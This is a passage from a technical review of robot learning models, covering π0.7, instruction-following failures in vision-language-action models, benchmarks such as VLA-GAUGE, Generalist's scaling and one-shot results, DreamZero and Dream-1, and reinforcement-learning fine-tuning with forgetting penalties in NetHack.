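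During training, many of the subgoal images are real frames from later in the same recording. When π0.7 controls a robot, a separate world model generates them. Ai and colleagues built this world model from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. The world model takes the current camera images and the subtask text and generates the view from each camera at the end of the subtask. These images can show details that an instruction like "open the fridge" leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

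Generating a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end GPUs, so the robot keeps moving during generation. The world model starts a new set whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Some training examples also use generated images, so that π0.7 learns to cope with their flaws.

### Learning from failures and from specialists

A model trained to imitate demonstrations also copies their mistakes, so developers usually discard poor recordings. Ai and colleagues kept them and had people score each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contained mistakes. When the robot is running, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recorded range. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses game scores in much the same way.

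π0.7 can also exaggerate the effect of the labels, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. It compares its predictions with and without the labels and moves further in the direction that the labels favour. In the ideal case, the probability of an action becomes proportional to

P(action | labels) × [P(action | labels) / P(action | no labels)]^β

Suppose the model would make a clean grasp 30% of the time without labels and 60% with them. If β is 1.7, one of the values the team used, the formula raises the chance of a clean grasp to about 93%.

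The labels let π0.7 learn from robots' own attempts as well as from human demonstrations. Its training data include failures, recordings from tests of earlier models, and attempts by π\*0.6, an earlier model that Physical Intelligence trained with reward to specialise in single tasks. π0.7 imitates the specialised versions of π\*0.6 and does no reinforcement learning of its own.

Without any fine-tuning, a single π0.7 model performed about as well as the separate π\*0.6 specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It completed more boxes and more items of varied laundry per hour than the specialists did. These results show that one network can match several specialists, which Gato could not do on Atari. They don't demonstrate generalisation to new tasks, because all of these tasks were in the training data.

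The team then trained one version of π0.7 without the speed, quality and mistake labels, and another without the robots' own attempts. Both did worse than the full model on every task from the π\*0.6 tests, and the differences were biggest in successes per hour.

Another experiment tested whether the labels make poor data useful. The team sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it, with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the weaker demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. Lee and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the Multi-Game Decision Transformer.

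### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual instructions

Ai and colleagues tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. The rooms were cluttered, so the robot could have done many things other than what it was told. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6.

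The team also tested unusually worded instructions, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. All three models could follow simple requests for a spoon, but π0.7 did much better than the other two on the unusual ones, and better still with subgoal images. The world model was trained on many captioned images, so it can turn an indirect description into a picture of the right object.

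In two tests, robots had to do the opposite of what they had practised. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but the first test had them swap the two. In the second, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the team had only collected data for moving it from a fridge to a microwave. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models on both tests, but it needed subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task.

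Like moving the coin in CoinRun, these tests can reveal a habit that the normal instruction would hide.

### Folding a shirt with a different robot

Most of Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding data came from a light robot with two small arms. The team tested π0.7's folding on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and stand at the sides of the table. The model's training data included these arms doing other jobs but never folding laundry, so only the combination of task and robot was new.

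For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced robot operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and each made three attempts without practising first.

| | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

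π0.7 did about as well as the operators, though the numbers are too small for a precise comparison. If people succeed in 24 of 30 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. (The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 24 successes in 30 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.) The operators were also working through an awkward machine. People folding shirts with their own hands would surely do better.

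π0.7 did more than replay the original movements. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the position of the larger arms.

π0.7 adapted in a similar way when putting shirts into a paper bag. The small robot holds the bag open with one arm and fills it with the other. A single UR5e arm has only one gripper but can reach higher, so π0.7 lowered the shirts into the bag. The earlier models did much worse on this task. On easier transfers, such as setting a table, π0.5 and π0.6 also did well, so the earlier models already had some ability to transfer between robots.

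### Talking a robot through a new task

π0.7 could perform some short new tasks from a single instruction, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or spinning a desk fan. Longer ones were too difficult. Asked simply to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task of several stages that can take up to five minutes, it would not have succeeded.

The team found that a person could coach π0.7 through loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel by giving it one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" or "open the air fryer". The company had no robot recordings of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from elsewhere. The earlier models did very poorly because they could not reliably follow the coach's instructions.

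In coaching, the human plans the steps and π0.7 carries them out. To replace the human, the team fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the coaching sessions, so that it looks at the scene and produces the next instruction. This training required no new demonstrations of movement. On five new tasks, π0.7 did roughly as well with the model's instructions as with a human's. Speaking a few sentences is much easier than steering two robot arms, so this could be a practical way to teach tasks that consist of familiar movements, though it would not help with a movement that π0.7 cannot make.

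### Does more varied data help?

Ai and colleagues also tested the value of varied data. They trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On short tasks absent from training, the model trained without the most varied data did much worse than the other.

Mediratta and colleagues had found the same for recorded play in Procgen, and the new result extends the finding to physical robots. However, the most varied fifth may also have contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks, in which case the benefit came more from a few relevant examples than from variety itself. Variety and relevance are hard to separate for someone collecting data before knowing the eventual task, since collecting varied data is also the best way to include relevant examples.

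Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that a robot may have performed a similar action under a different label or as part of another job. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that users benefit whether or not a task is truly new. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working robot, but the 60–80% range can't predict performance on a task unlike any in the data, and a company with a different dataset shouldn't expect the same figures.

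### Policies that ignore their instructions

Many vision-language-action models follow instructions badly, even though they are built on models that understand language well. Xu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. A ten-second recording at 50 steps per second contains 500 pairs of images and actions but usually only one instruction. If a scene always appears with the same task, the policy can predict every action from the images without using the instruction.

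LIBERO, a popular set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, makes this easy to overlook because models usually train and test on the same instructions. A modified version, LIBERO-PRO, either swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Xu and colleagues report that π0 and another model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 0% of attempts with either change. π0.5 succeeded in up to 38% of attempts when the objects were swapped, but in no more than 1% when the instruction named a different object.

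Xu and colleagues blame the action expert, the part of the network that moves the robot. It starts with random weights and learns only from the unbalanced data. They propose training it first on images and actions without instructions, then adding language. This extra stage raised success at picking up unfamiliar objects in simulation from 56% to 84%. On LIBERO-PRO, their best model averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. Pretraining on text and images therefore leaves out the action expert, which also benefits from pretraining.

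Rewording an instruction can also cause failures. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) used ten LIBERO tasks that all start from the same scene, so a policy needs the instruction to know what to do. They trained the action modules with the original wording, then tested them with new wording for the same tasks.

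| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 74% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98% | 47% |
| SmolVLA | 72% | 4% |

The models' movements usually still reflected the correct task after an instruction was reworded. Yin and Zhang compared the movement that each reworded instruction produced with the movements for all ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5 and 68% for VLA-Adapter, compared with 10% by chance. Replacing one of VLA-Adapter's internal signals with the signal from the original wording raised its success rate from 60% to 96%. VLA-Adapter had kept the information about the task, but its action module could not use it reliably.

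In these two studies, π0.5 handles new wording fairly well but fails almost completely when asked for a different object. A likely explanation is that, after fine-tuning on a few tasks, π0.5 uses the instruction to choose among those tasks. This would let it recognise a familiar task in new words but not perform a new one. Xu and colleagues cite several earlier benchmarks that found the same behaviour in most models of this type. π0.7's success at putting dishes in the bin suggests that this behaviour is avoidable, at least before any fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks.

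### An independent test of 12 models

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the broadest independent test so far, compares 12 vision-language-action models on 270 simulated tasks built on LIBERO. The tasks fall into six groups, which test vision, understanding of instructions, common knowledge, spatial reasoning, choice of action and the ability to combine several skills. Some tasks are new examples of the kinds found in LIBERO's training data, and others involve new types of object, layout, instruction or task structure.

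Each model attempted every task 50 times with its weights fixed. The zero-shot score is the model's average success rate across the six groups. The R-Score measures how much of that performance remains when the simulator adds several disturbances at once, such as a shifted camera image and errors in the arm's movements. An R-Score of 100 means the disturbances made no difference.

| Model | Zero-shot score, all tasks | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task | Average R-Score |
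|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.0% | 64.1% | 45.5% | 21.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 33.6% | 47.2% | 14.8% | 10.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 24.3% | 37.3% | 3.2% | 7.7 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 8.0% | 12.3% | 0.9% | 3.8 |
| Average of all 12 models | 22.3% | 32.9% | 7.2% | 9.3 |

SimpleVLA-RL, which was trained further with reward, had previously scored 99.1% on LIBERO itself. A nearly perfect score on practised tasks is therefore a very poor guide to performance on new ones. Combining skills in new kinds of task was especially hard. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 22% of attempts. Model size explains little, since π0.5 has 3 billion parameters and easily beat five models with 7 to 9 billion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may have done better partly because its training data was varied.

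Some features of the test lower the scores. The time limit for each group is only 1.1 times the average time people needed, so a slow but competent policy can fail. Xiao and colleagues also chose the disturbances by looking for combinations that badly impaired both π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. The R-Scores therefore measure performance under unusually difficult conditions, and a robot in an ordinary workplace might do much better.

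π0.7 was not among the 12 models, so its own score is unknown. The results bear on it indirectly. They show that its predecessor π0.5 generalised much better than its rivals but still failed more than half of the new kinds of task. π0.7 has more varied data and a richer prompt, which address some of these weaknesses, and Ai and colleagues tested it on real robots without first adapting it to a small benchmark. Its higher success rates could reflect real progress, easier tasks or both. Running π0.5 and π0.7 on the same independent tasks would help to separate these explanations.

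Xiao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could fix the failures. They found 27 tasks that every model had failed in every attempt, set aside six for testing and created variations of the other 21. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of each training task and variation, about 5,200 in all. Its average score on the six held-out tasks rose by 72.4 percentage points. The test set was small, and the study did not train a model from scratch for comparison, but the result suggests that some failures are fairly easy to correct with the right data, even when models fail every zero-shot attempt.

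Companies are already using Physical Intelligence's models in this way. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots. One customer, Almond, spent four days using the service to develop a policy that lets its robot smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Physical Intelligence gives no success rates for these projects.

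### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the founder of the robotics company Figure announced that its humanoid, using a model called Helix 2.5, had worked in 30 rented homes it had never entered before (Adcock, 2026). As 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains, the robot had already trained elsewhere to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels, so the homes and objects were new but the chores were not. Figure compared two models with the same design and the same data for these chores. The one that started from random weights completed about 9% of its attempts, while the one pretrained on recordings of human behaviour completed 56%. An attempt counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole chore without human intervention. This is a clean test of pretraining, although it ignores the data and computing that pretraining required. Helix 2.5 did not start from a vision-language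 model, so recordings of human behaviour may be an alternative to web text and images for pretraining robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new robot within a few hours. However, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's own figures show that its robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

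## GEN-1.5 and Dream-1: one demonstration as a prompt, and pretraining on video

π0.7 starts from a model of images and text, partly because recordings of robots are so scarce. The robotics company Generalist has tried to end that scarcity by recording physical work on a very large scale and training on it from the ground up. With enough data, it could look for two things familiar from language models: a scaling law, and the ability to pick up a task from one example in the prompt. Dream Labs, a newer company, starts from a model that generates video.

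### A scaling law for robot data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces.

The team first varied the size of the network. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve at predicting actions in a task held out of training. Three sizes, two of them nearly equal, are too few to establish a scaling law.

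The team then varied the amount of pretraining data. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and measured its error in predicting the next action. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the error on a set of tasks followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The report's text gives no value for α, so the values in this table are illustrative.

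| α | Error after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% of what it was | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 | 87% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 81% | 10 times |

Each doubling of the dataset requires twice as much new data as the last. At the 10,000 new hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, the first doubling would take 27 weeks and the second 54. Collection has sped up since then, and Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) put the total at over 500,000 hours by April.

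Such a law helps a company decide whether to buy more pretraining data or more recordings of one customer's task. A different kind of task would need its own fit. The real error must level off above zero as D grows, because two people opening the same jar move differently and no model can predict every action perfectly. The formula leaves this out, so its predicted error approaches zero, and we can't determine where the real curve flattens from a fit to the data so far.

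A robot's success rate also does not change in proportion to its prediction error. If a task has 50 steps and the robot must get all of them right, a robot that fails 2% of steps completes the task 36% of the time, and one that fails 1% completes it 61% of the time. A gradual fall in error can therefore produce a sudden jump in success, or almost no change if the robot already succeeded or failed almost every time.

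Generalist measured success on real robots using blind comparisons. More pretraining data led to higher success rates after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task-specific recordings. Different people collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, which rules out the simplest kind of leakage. But the highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, also required more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

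The company also concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the evidence it published is thin. It compares models pretrained on eight datasets without giving the datasets' sizes, and the models' prediction errors differ by less than 5%.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports the company's figures of 99% average success on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with one hour of robot data per task. Generalist had also changed the pretraining, the fine-tuning and the software that runs the model, and had added reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale alone.

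### One demonstration in the prompt

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that had been pretraining for more than eight months. Its memory holds the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. A user prompts it by filling 3 to 12 seconds of that memory with a demonstration that includes both images and movements. The demonstration can come from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from an earlier attempt by the robot. The model then tries the task with its weights fixed.

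The tests covered ten short tasks, including opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet. Фокин (2026), in *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, adds that the robot was stationary, had two arms and worked at a table. With one demonstration, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten steps of fine-tuning on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised this to 83%. A single step of fine-tuning on one minute of data gave a 66.5% success rate on one held-out task.

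These figures are striking for so little data, but Generalist doesn't report the number of attempts or the score for each task. It says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, but doesn't break down the failures further.

A more serious omission is the lack of a control with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of the wrong task. A model that has watched thousands of people open jars might try to open any jar in front of it, even without a demonstration. The company's videos suggest that the prompt does matter. In one, a person swaps the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and the robot goes from unzipping a pouch to taking money out of it. In another, both demonstrations are in memory at once, and the robot carries out one after the other. But the company chose which videos to show, and a success rate for each control would be much better evidence.

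GEN-1.5 was not trained to use demonstrations in this way. Its training data consisted of continuous stretches of activity, with no examples inserted at the start. Generalist suggests that the ability may come from repetition in physical work. Someone packing boxes may repeat the same movements several times within 30 seconds, so a model can predict the next movement by copying the last cycle. This explanation is plausible but untested. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) covers similar work at the companies Skild and Rhoda. Paxton notes that robot models often need specific training to use an earlier video.

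Paxton also explains that prompting a robot this way is useful because a demonstration shows details that an instruction like "Put away the groceries" leaves out, such as where the milk goes and which way the labels should face.

### Specifying a task or teaching a skill

GEN-1.5 almost certainly has the necessary skills already and uses the demonstration only to identify which behaviour is wanted. Similarly, a five-second clip is enough to show a juggler which pattern you want, but someone who can't juggle would still drop the balls despite understanding the clip equally well.

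A 12-second demonstration contains about 1,200 actions at the model's rate of 100 per second, all from one successful attempt. It doesn't show what to do if the lid slips or the jar is further to the left. The robot can sometimes cope with such changes, so it must have learned to do that in pretraining. It mainly uses the demonstration to choose among its many possible behaviours. The demonstrations given to Vintix II probably worked similarly. A demonstration didn't help AdA solve Spacer Tool, a task whose key situation was extremely rare in AdA's training.

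Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows" and points out that ten steps of fine-tuning change the weights by less than 0.15%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a small change spread across a large network can have a big effect on behaviour.

The best evidence against this modest reading is the model's improvisation. After being fine-tuned on five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it into the bowl. A search of almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes found nothing closely similar. Recombining familiar movements to this extent is valuable, but these are selected episodes, and scooping is not a new motor skill in the way juggling would be.

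Generalist could test this directly by using the same search tool to rank many tasks by their distance from the closest pretraining recording, then measuring how quickly success falls as the distance grows.

### Looking up demonstrations

GEN-1.5's memory holds only a few demonstrations, and a person has to choose them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, instead keep a library of demonstrations that the policy searches at every step. The recordings come from a body that is cheaper to record than the robot, such as a human hand. For each new task, users add recordings to the library without changing the policy's weights.

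The method finds the stored moment that best matches the current scene and takes the movement that followed it. The policy then predicts a correction:

robot's action = retrieved action + correction

The policy trains on pairs of demonstrations, one from each body, to learn how the robot's movements should differ from those in the library. Suppose a person's hand moves 10 cm to reach a bottle, but the robot's longer gripper needs to move only 8 cm. The retrieved action is 10 cm and the correct adjustment is −2 cm.

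Park and colleagues tested this in two simulators. In PushT, the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target angle. They trained it on two angles and tested it on seven others. In RoboTwin, the policy controls a pair of robot arms, and they tested it on five new tasks.

| Method | PushT, new angles | RoboTwin, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the library | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Training on the other body's recordings as well | 19.1% | 10.0% |
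| Replaying the closest demonstration | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Retrieval with a learned correction | 34.9% | 31.5% |

On RoboTwin, simple replay accounts for 22 of the 27.5 percentage points gained. The learned correction matters more on PushT, where replay closes less than half the gap.

The team also fine-tuned a real robot's policy on 25 pairs of demonstrations of opening a cabinet, then tested it separately on putting a bottle in a box and on closing the cabinet. The library held ten human-hand recordings of each of these two tasks. With the library, the robot put the bottle in the box in 8 of 10 attempts and closed the cabinet in 3 of 10. Without it, the robot repeated the cabinet-opening movement whatever the task, succeeding once with the bottle and never at closing the cabinet.

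Apart from the bottle task, these success rates are lower than GEN-1.5's 59%, but the tasks differ and the policy learned control from far less data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. An advantage of retrieval is that its library can keep growing. Its main limitation is that both bodies' movements must be recorded in the same terms, so recordings from a five-fingered hand can't guide a simple gripper unless someone first reduces them to wrist position and whether the grip is open. Ordinary web video can't be used either, because it includes no movement data.

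### Predicting video as well as actions

World-action models are designed to use ordinary video. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that vision-language models learn from still images what a shoelace is but not how one comes undone. A model that generates video must learn something about how objects move. The team, at NVIDIA, built DreamZero, a robot policy, from an open video generator with 14 billion parameters.

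DreamZero predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video and the robot's actions together. The joint prediction splits into two parts:

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past and future video)

The first part is predicting what the scene will look like if the robot follows the instruction, and web video helps with this. The second is working out which movements would produce those images, which is called inverse dynamics. If the predicted video shows the gripper moving left, the action is to move left, whether the task is ironing or picking up fruit. Every recording of the robot is therefore useful for learning this second part. π0.7 also acts on generated images of the near future, but a separate model produces them. In DreamZero, one network learns both parts together.

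Once the robot has moved, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which stops errors in the predicted video from building up. Speed was the main obstacle. The first version took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, and the team cut the planning time to 0.15 seconds on expensive hardware.

### How well DreamZero generalises

Ye and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, for about 500 hours in 22 places such as homes and supermarkets. They tested DreamZero in a different location with new objects. Folding a shirt of a new colour counted as a familiar task, while folding socks counted as new because it requires a different motion. Each model made 80 attempts at ten familiar tasks and 80 at ten new ones, including ironing and untying shoelaces. Scores are the average share of each task completed.

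| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best vision-language-action model, pretrained on other robots | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Vision-language-action models with no earlier robot data | Near 0% | Below 1% |

All the models trained on the same 500 hours of data, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that pretraining on video helps. Vision-language-action models scaled up to DreamZero's size still scored zero on the easiest tasks in a shorter training run. These scores may be so low partly because the training recipe suits DreamZero better, and it would help if another group repeated the comparison.

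Partial credit makes the results look better than they are. On a different robot, DreamZero completed 49% of a new task on average but fully succeeded in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40. DreamZero did better, but few people would call either a dependable zero-shot policy.

Most of DreamZero's failures occurred because it predicted a video of the wrong future and then accurately carried out what the video showed. A better video generator should therefore give a better policy. Replacing a 5-billion-parameter generator with the 14-billion-parameter one raised the score on easy tasks from 21% to 50%, though Ye and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

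Pretraining on video doesn't by itself produce a policy that generalises, and varied robot data still matters. Training on 500 hours of varied recordings gave a score of 50%, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repetitive ones. Park and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their policy also started from a video model, but it learned control from very narrow data. Without retrieval, it did no better on new PushT angles than π0.5, which scored 6.6%.

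Ye and colleagues also added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no record of the movements. DreamZero's score on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%. The standard errors are about 8 and 10 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. If the effect is real, it matters because video of people is far more plentiful than robot data.

The team fine-tuned DreamZero on 30 minutes of data from another two-armed robot, the YAM. The model could then follow instructions involving objects absent from that data, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The team gives no success rate for this test. The two robots have similar grippers, which probably made the transfer easier.

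### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

The YAM result led some of the team to found Dream Labs. In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1 as a model that needs no data from a new robot. Customers connect a robot to it over the internet, at prices starting from $3 an hour. Dream Labs says it works on many two-armed robots with parallel grippers, including the 18-year-old PR2, and on new tasks in new places. The examples include folding a shirt and putting an egg in a carton.

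吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, explains that this is possible because Dream-1 outputs the position of each gripper and whether it should open or close, rather than commands for every joint. A gripper can move 10 cm to the left on almost any arm, even though the joints have to turn by different amounts. Different robots can therefore share one set of actions, much as SIMA 2's games share a keyboard and mouse.

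The same design limits Dream-1. It doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when the elbow would hit something or a joint can't turn far enough. According to 吕, it also doesn't cover walking, hands with fingers or whole-body control. Dream Labs sells fine-tuning on a few demonstrations for cases where the zero-shot model isn't good enough.

Dream Labs presents videos of 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five selected attempts each, and 21 clips of real ones. These show that Dream-1 can sometimes control a robot it has never encountered, but not how often it fails. In the company's own evaluation, Dream-1 had an average task score of 59%, at about a sixteenth of the cost per attempt of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. As 吕 points out, this isn't a success rate in a home or factory. It also isn't comparable with GEN-1.5's 59%, which comes from different tasks and a different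 measure. Dream Labs describes its results as "early signs" of generalisation to new robots, which seems about right.

### Tests by outsiders

DreamZero has the best-documented results of these systems, with published tasks, numbers of attempts and baselines. NVIDIA also released the model's weights and the code to run it on public benchmarks, so other groups can check its performance. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist announced GEN-1.5 without independent validation.

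This is normal in robotics. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes a company founded to run outside evaluations because laboratories mostly test their own models. The Dream-1 developer's website includes Robocurve among the model's early testers, in a clip of a robot standing three bottles upright, but the clip isn't an evaluation. Shared benchmarks are also appearing. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for both simulated and real robots.

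Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the broadest outside comparison, combines results from many robot-control benchmarks. In November, general-purpose language models took the first two places in its index, ahead of every policy designed for robots. Large-scale pretraining on video or physical work is therefore not the only way to get a capable robot policy, and may not be the best one. But Playground also found that the most capable systems cost the most to run, that robots remain slow, and that most real-robot tasks are still unsolved. If Dream-1's cost figures hold up, specialised models may be worth building just because they cost less.

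## NetHack and π*0.6: fine-tuning pretrained policies with reinforcement learning

Robot policies trained by imitation are seldom reliable enough to leave unattended. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time. Small errors lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes larger errors. Reinforcement learning should help, because the policy then learns from the situations it actually gets into. However, when researchers applied the simplest form of reinforcement learning to a good pretrained NetHack policy, its score fell to about an eighth of its original value.

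### Why reward is harder to learn from than demonstrations

Fine-tuning by imitation uses a fixed set of examples, each labelled with the correct action. The examples usually cover a task from beginning to end, so every pass through the data trains the policy on every stage.

Rewards do not show the policy which actions are correct, so algorithms such as PPO estimate how good an action was by comparing what followed with a value function's prediction. A policy pretrained by imitation has no value function, while one pretrained by offline reinforcement learning usually has one that undervalues anything missing from the recordings. In both cases the early estimates are poor, and updating the policy with them can damage one that was working, so performance often drops at the start of fine-tuning.

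Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also limits the policy's new data to the situations it reaches. Suppose a network can already play level five of a game but must start from level one. Until it gets past the early levels, all its new experience comes from them. Training on that experience changes weights that the network also uses for level five. Its play there gets worse, and the new data has no examples from level five to correct this.

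### Losing a skill before it is needed

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this can happen with only two states, A and B. The agent starts in A. It gets a reward of 1 for moving to B and for each further step it stays there, 0 for staying in A, and −1 for moving back to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy moves to B immediately and stays there, for a discounted return of 10.

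The agent's policy has one adjustable number, θ, which represents a network's shared weights. The agent leaves A with probability θ and stays in B with probability 2|θ − 0.5|.

| θ, the chance of leaving A | Chance of staying in B | Value, starting from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 100% | 0 |
| 0.11 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

Pretraining took place only in B, where θ = 0 is perfect. Fine-tuning starts in A, so the agent has to learn to leave. Training therefore raises θ, which also makes the agent less likely to stay in B. At θ = 0.11 the two effects balance and training stops, because any small change in θ would lower the value. The best policy is at θ = 1, but to get there the agent would have to pass through much worse policies. With a separate parameter for each state, it could learn to leave A without losing its skill in B.

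The team found the same problem with a simulated robot arm. They pretrained it to pull out a peg and to push an object around a wall, then gave it a longer task in which it had to hammer in a nail and push an object to a target before doing the two jobs it already knew. Plain fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch. Within 100,000 steps, the arm's success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. When the familiar jobs came first in the sequence, the arm did not forget them, and plain fine-tuning worked as well as the alternatives.

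### Ten thousand points in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so players need general strategies rather than memorised routes. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. The network scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, although the bot often went deeper. Because it imitated the bot imperfectly, the network seldom reached the levels where much of what it had learned would have been useful.

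One way to protect such knowledge is to penalise the policy for departing from its pretrained version:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × average over states s of KL(π_pre(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s))

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], summed over actions a

The KL term is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the new policy gives less probability to actions that the pretrained policy often chose. Suppose there are two actions and the pretrained policy chooses the first 90% of the time. The penalty is 0.37 if the new policy chooses it 50% of the time and 1.76 if it does so 10% of the time. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

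The researchers tried two versions of the penalty. Kickstarting applies it in states the agent is currently visiting, and behavioural cloning applies it in states from stored recordings. A third method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the network's weights, especially to the weights that matter most to its old behaviour. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games from the end of each training run, and the pretrained policy's score.

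| Policy | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch with reward | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting doubled the previous best score for a neural network. Plain fine-tuning failed even though the team had already trained a value function for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen, so the lack of a value function does not fully explain the failure.

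One flaw in the comparison is that, in the runs with a penalty, the team turned off a small bonus for random behaviour that their standard training settings include. If plain fine-tuning kept this bonus, the bonus may have sped up the collapse. All the runs used a single character, the Human Monk. A high score also isn't quite the same as playing well, since experts can finish the game with a low one.

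### What a penalty costs

Which states are best for the penalty depends on what the pretrained policy knows. One branch of the NetHack dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles that give no immediate reward but unlock valuable equipment. With behavioural cloning, the agent kept training on recordings of these puzzles, but with kickstarting it had trouble keeping the skill because it did not reach the puzzles early in fine-tuning.

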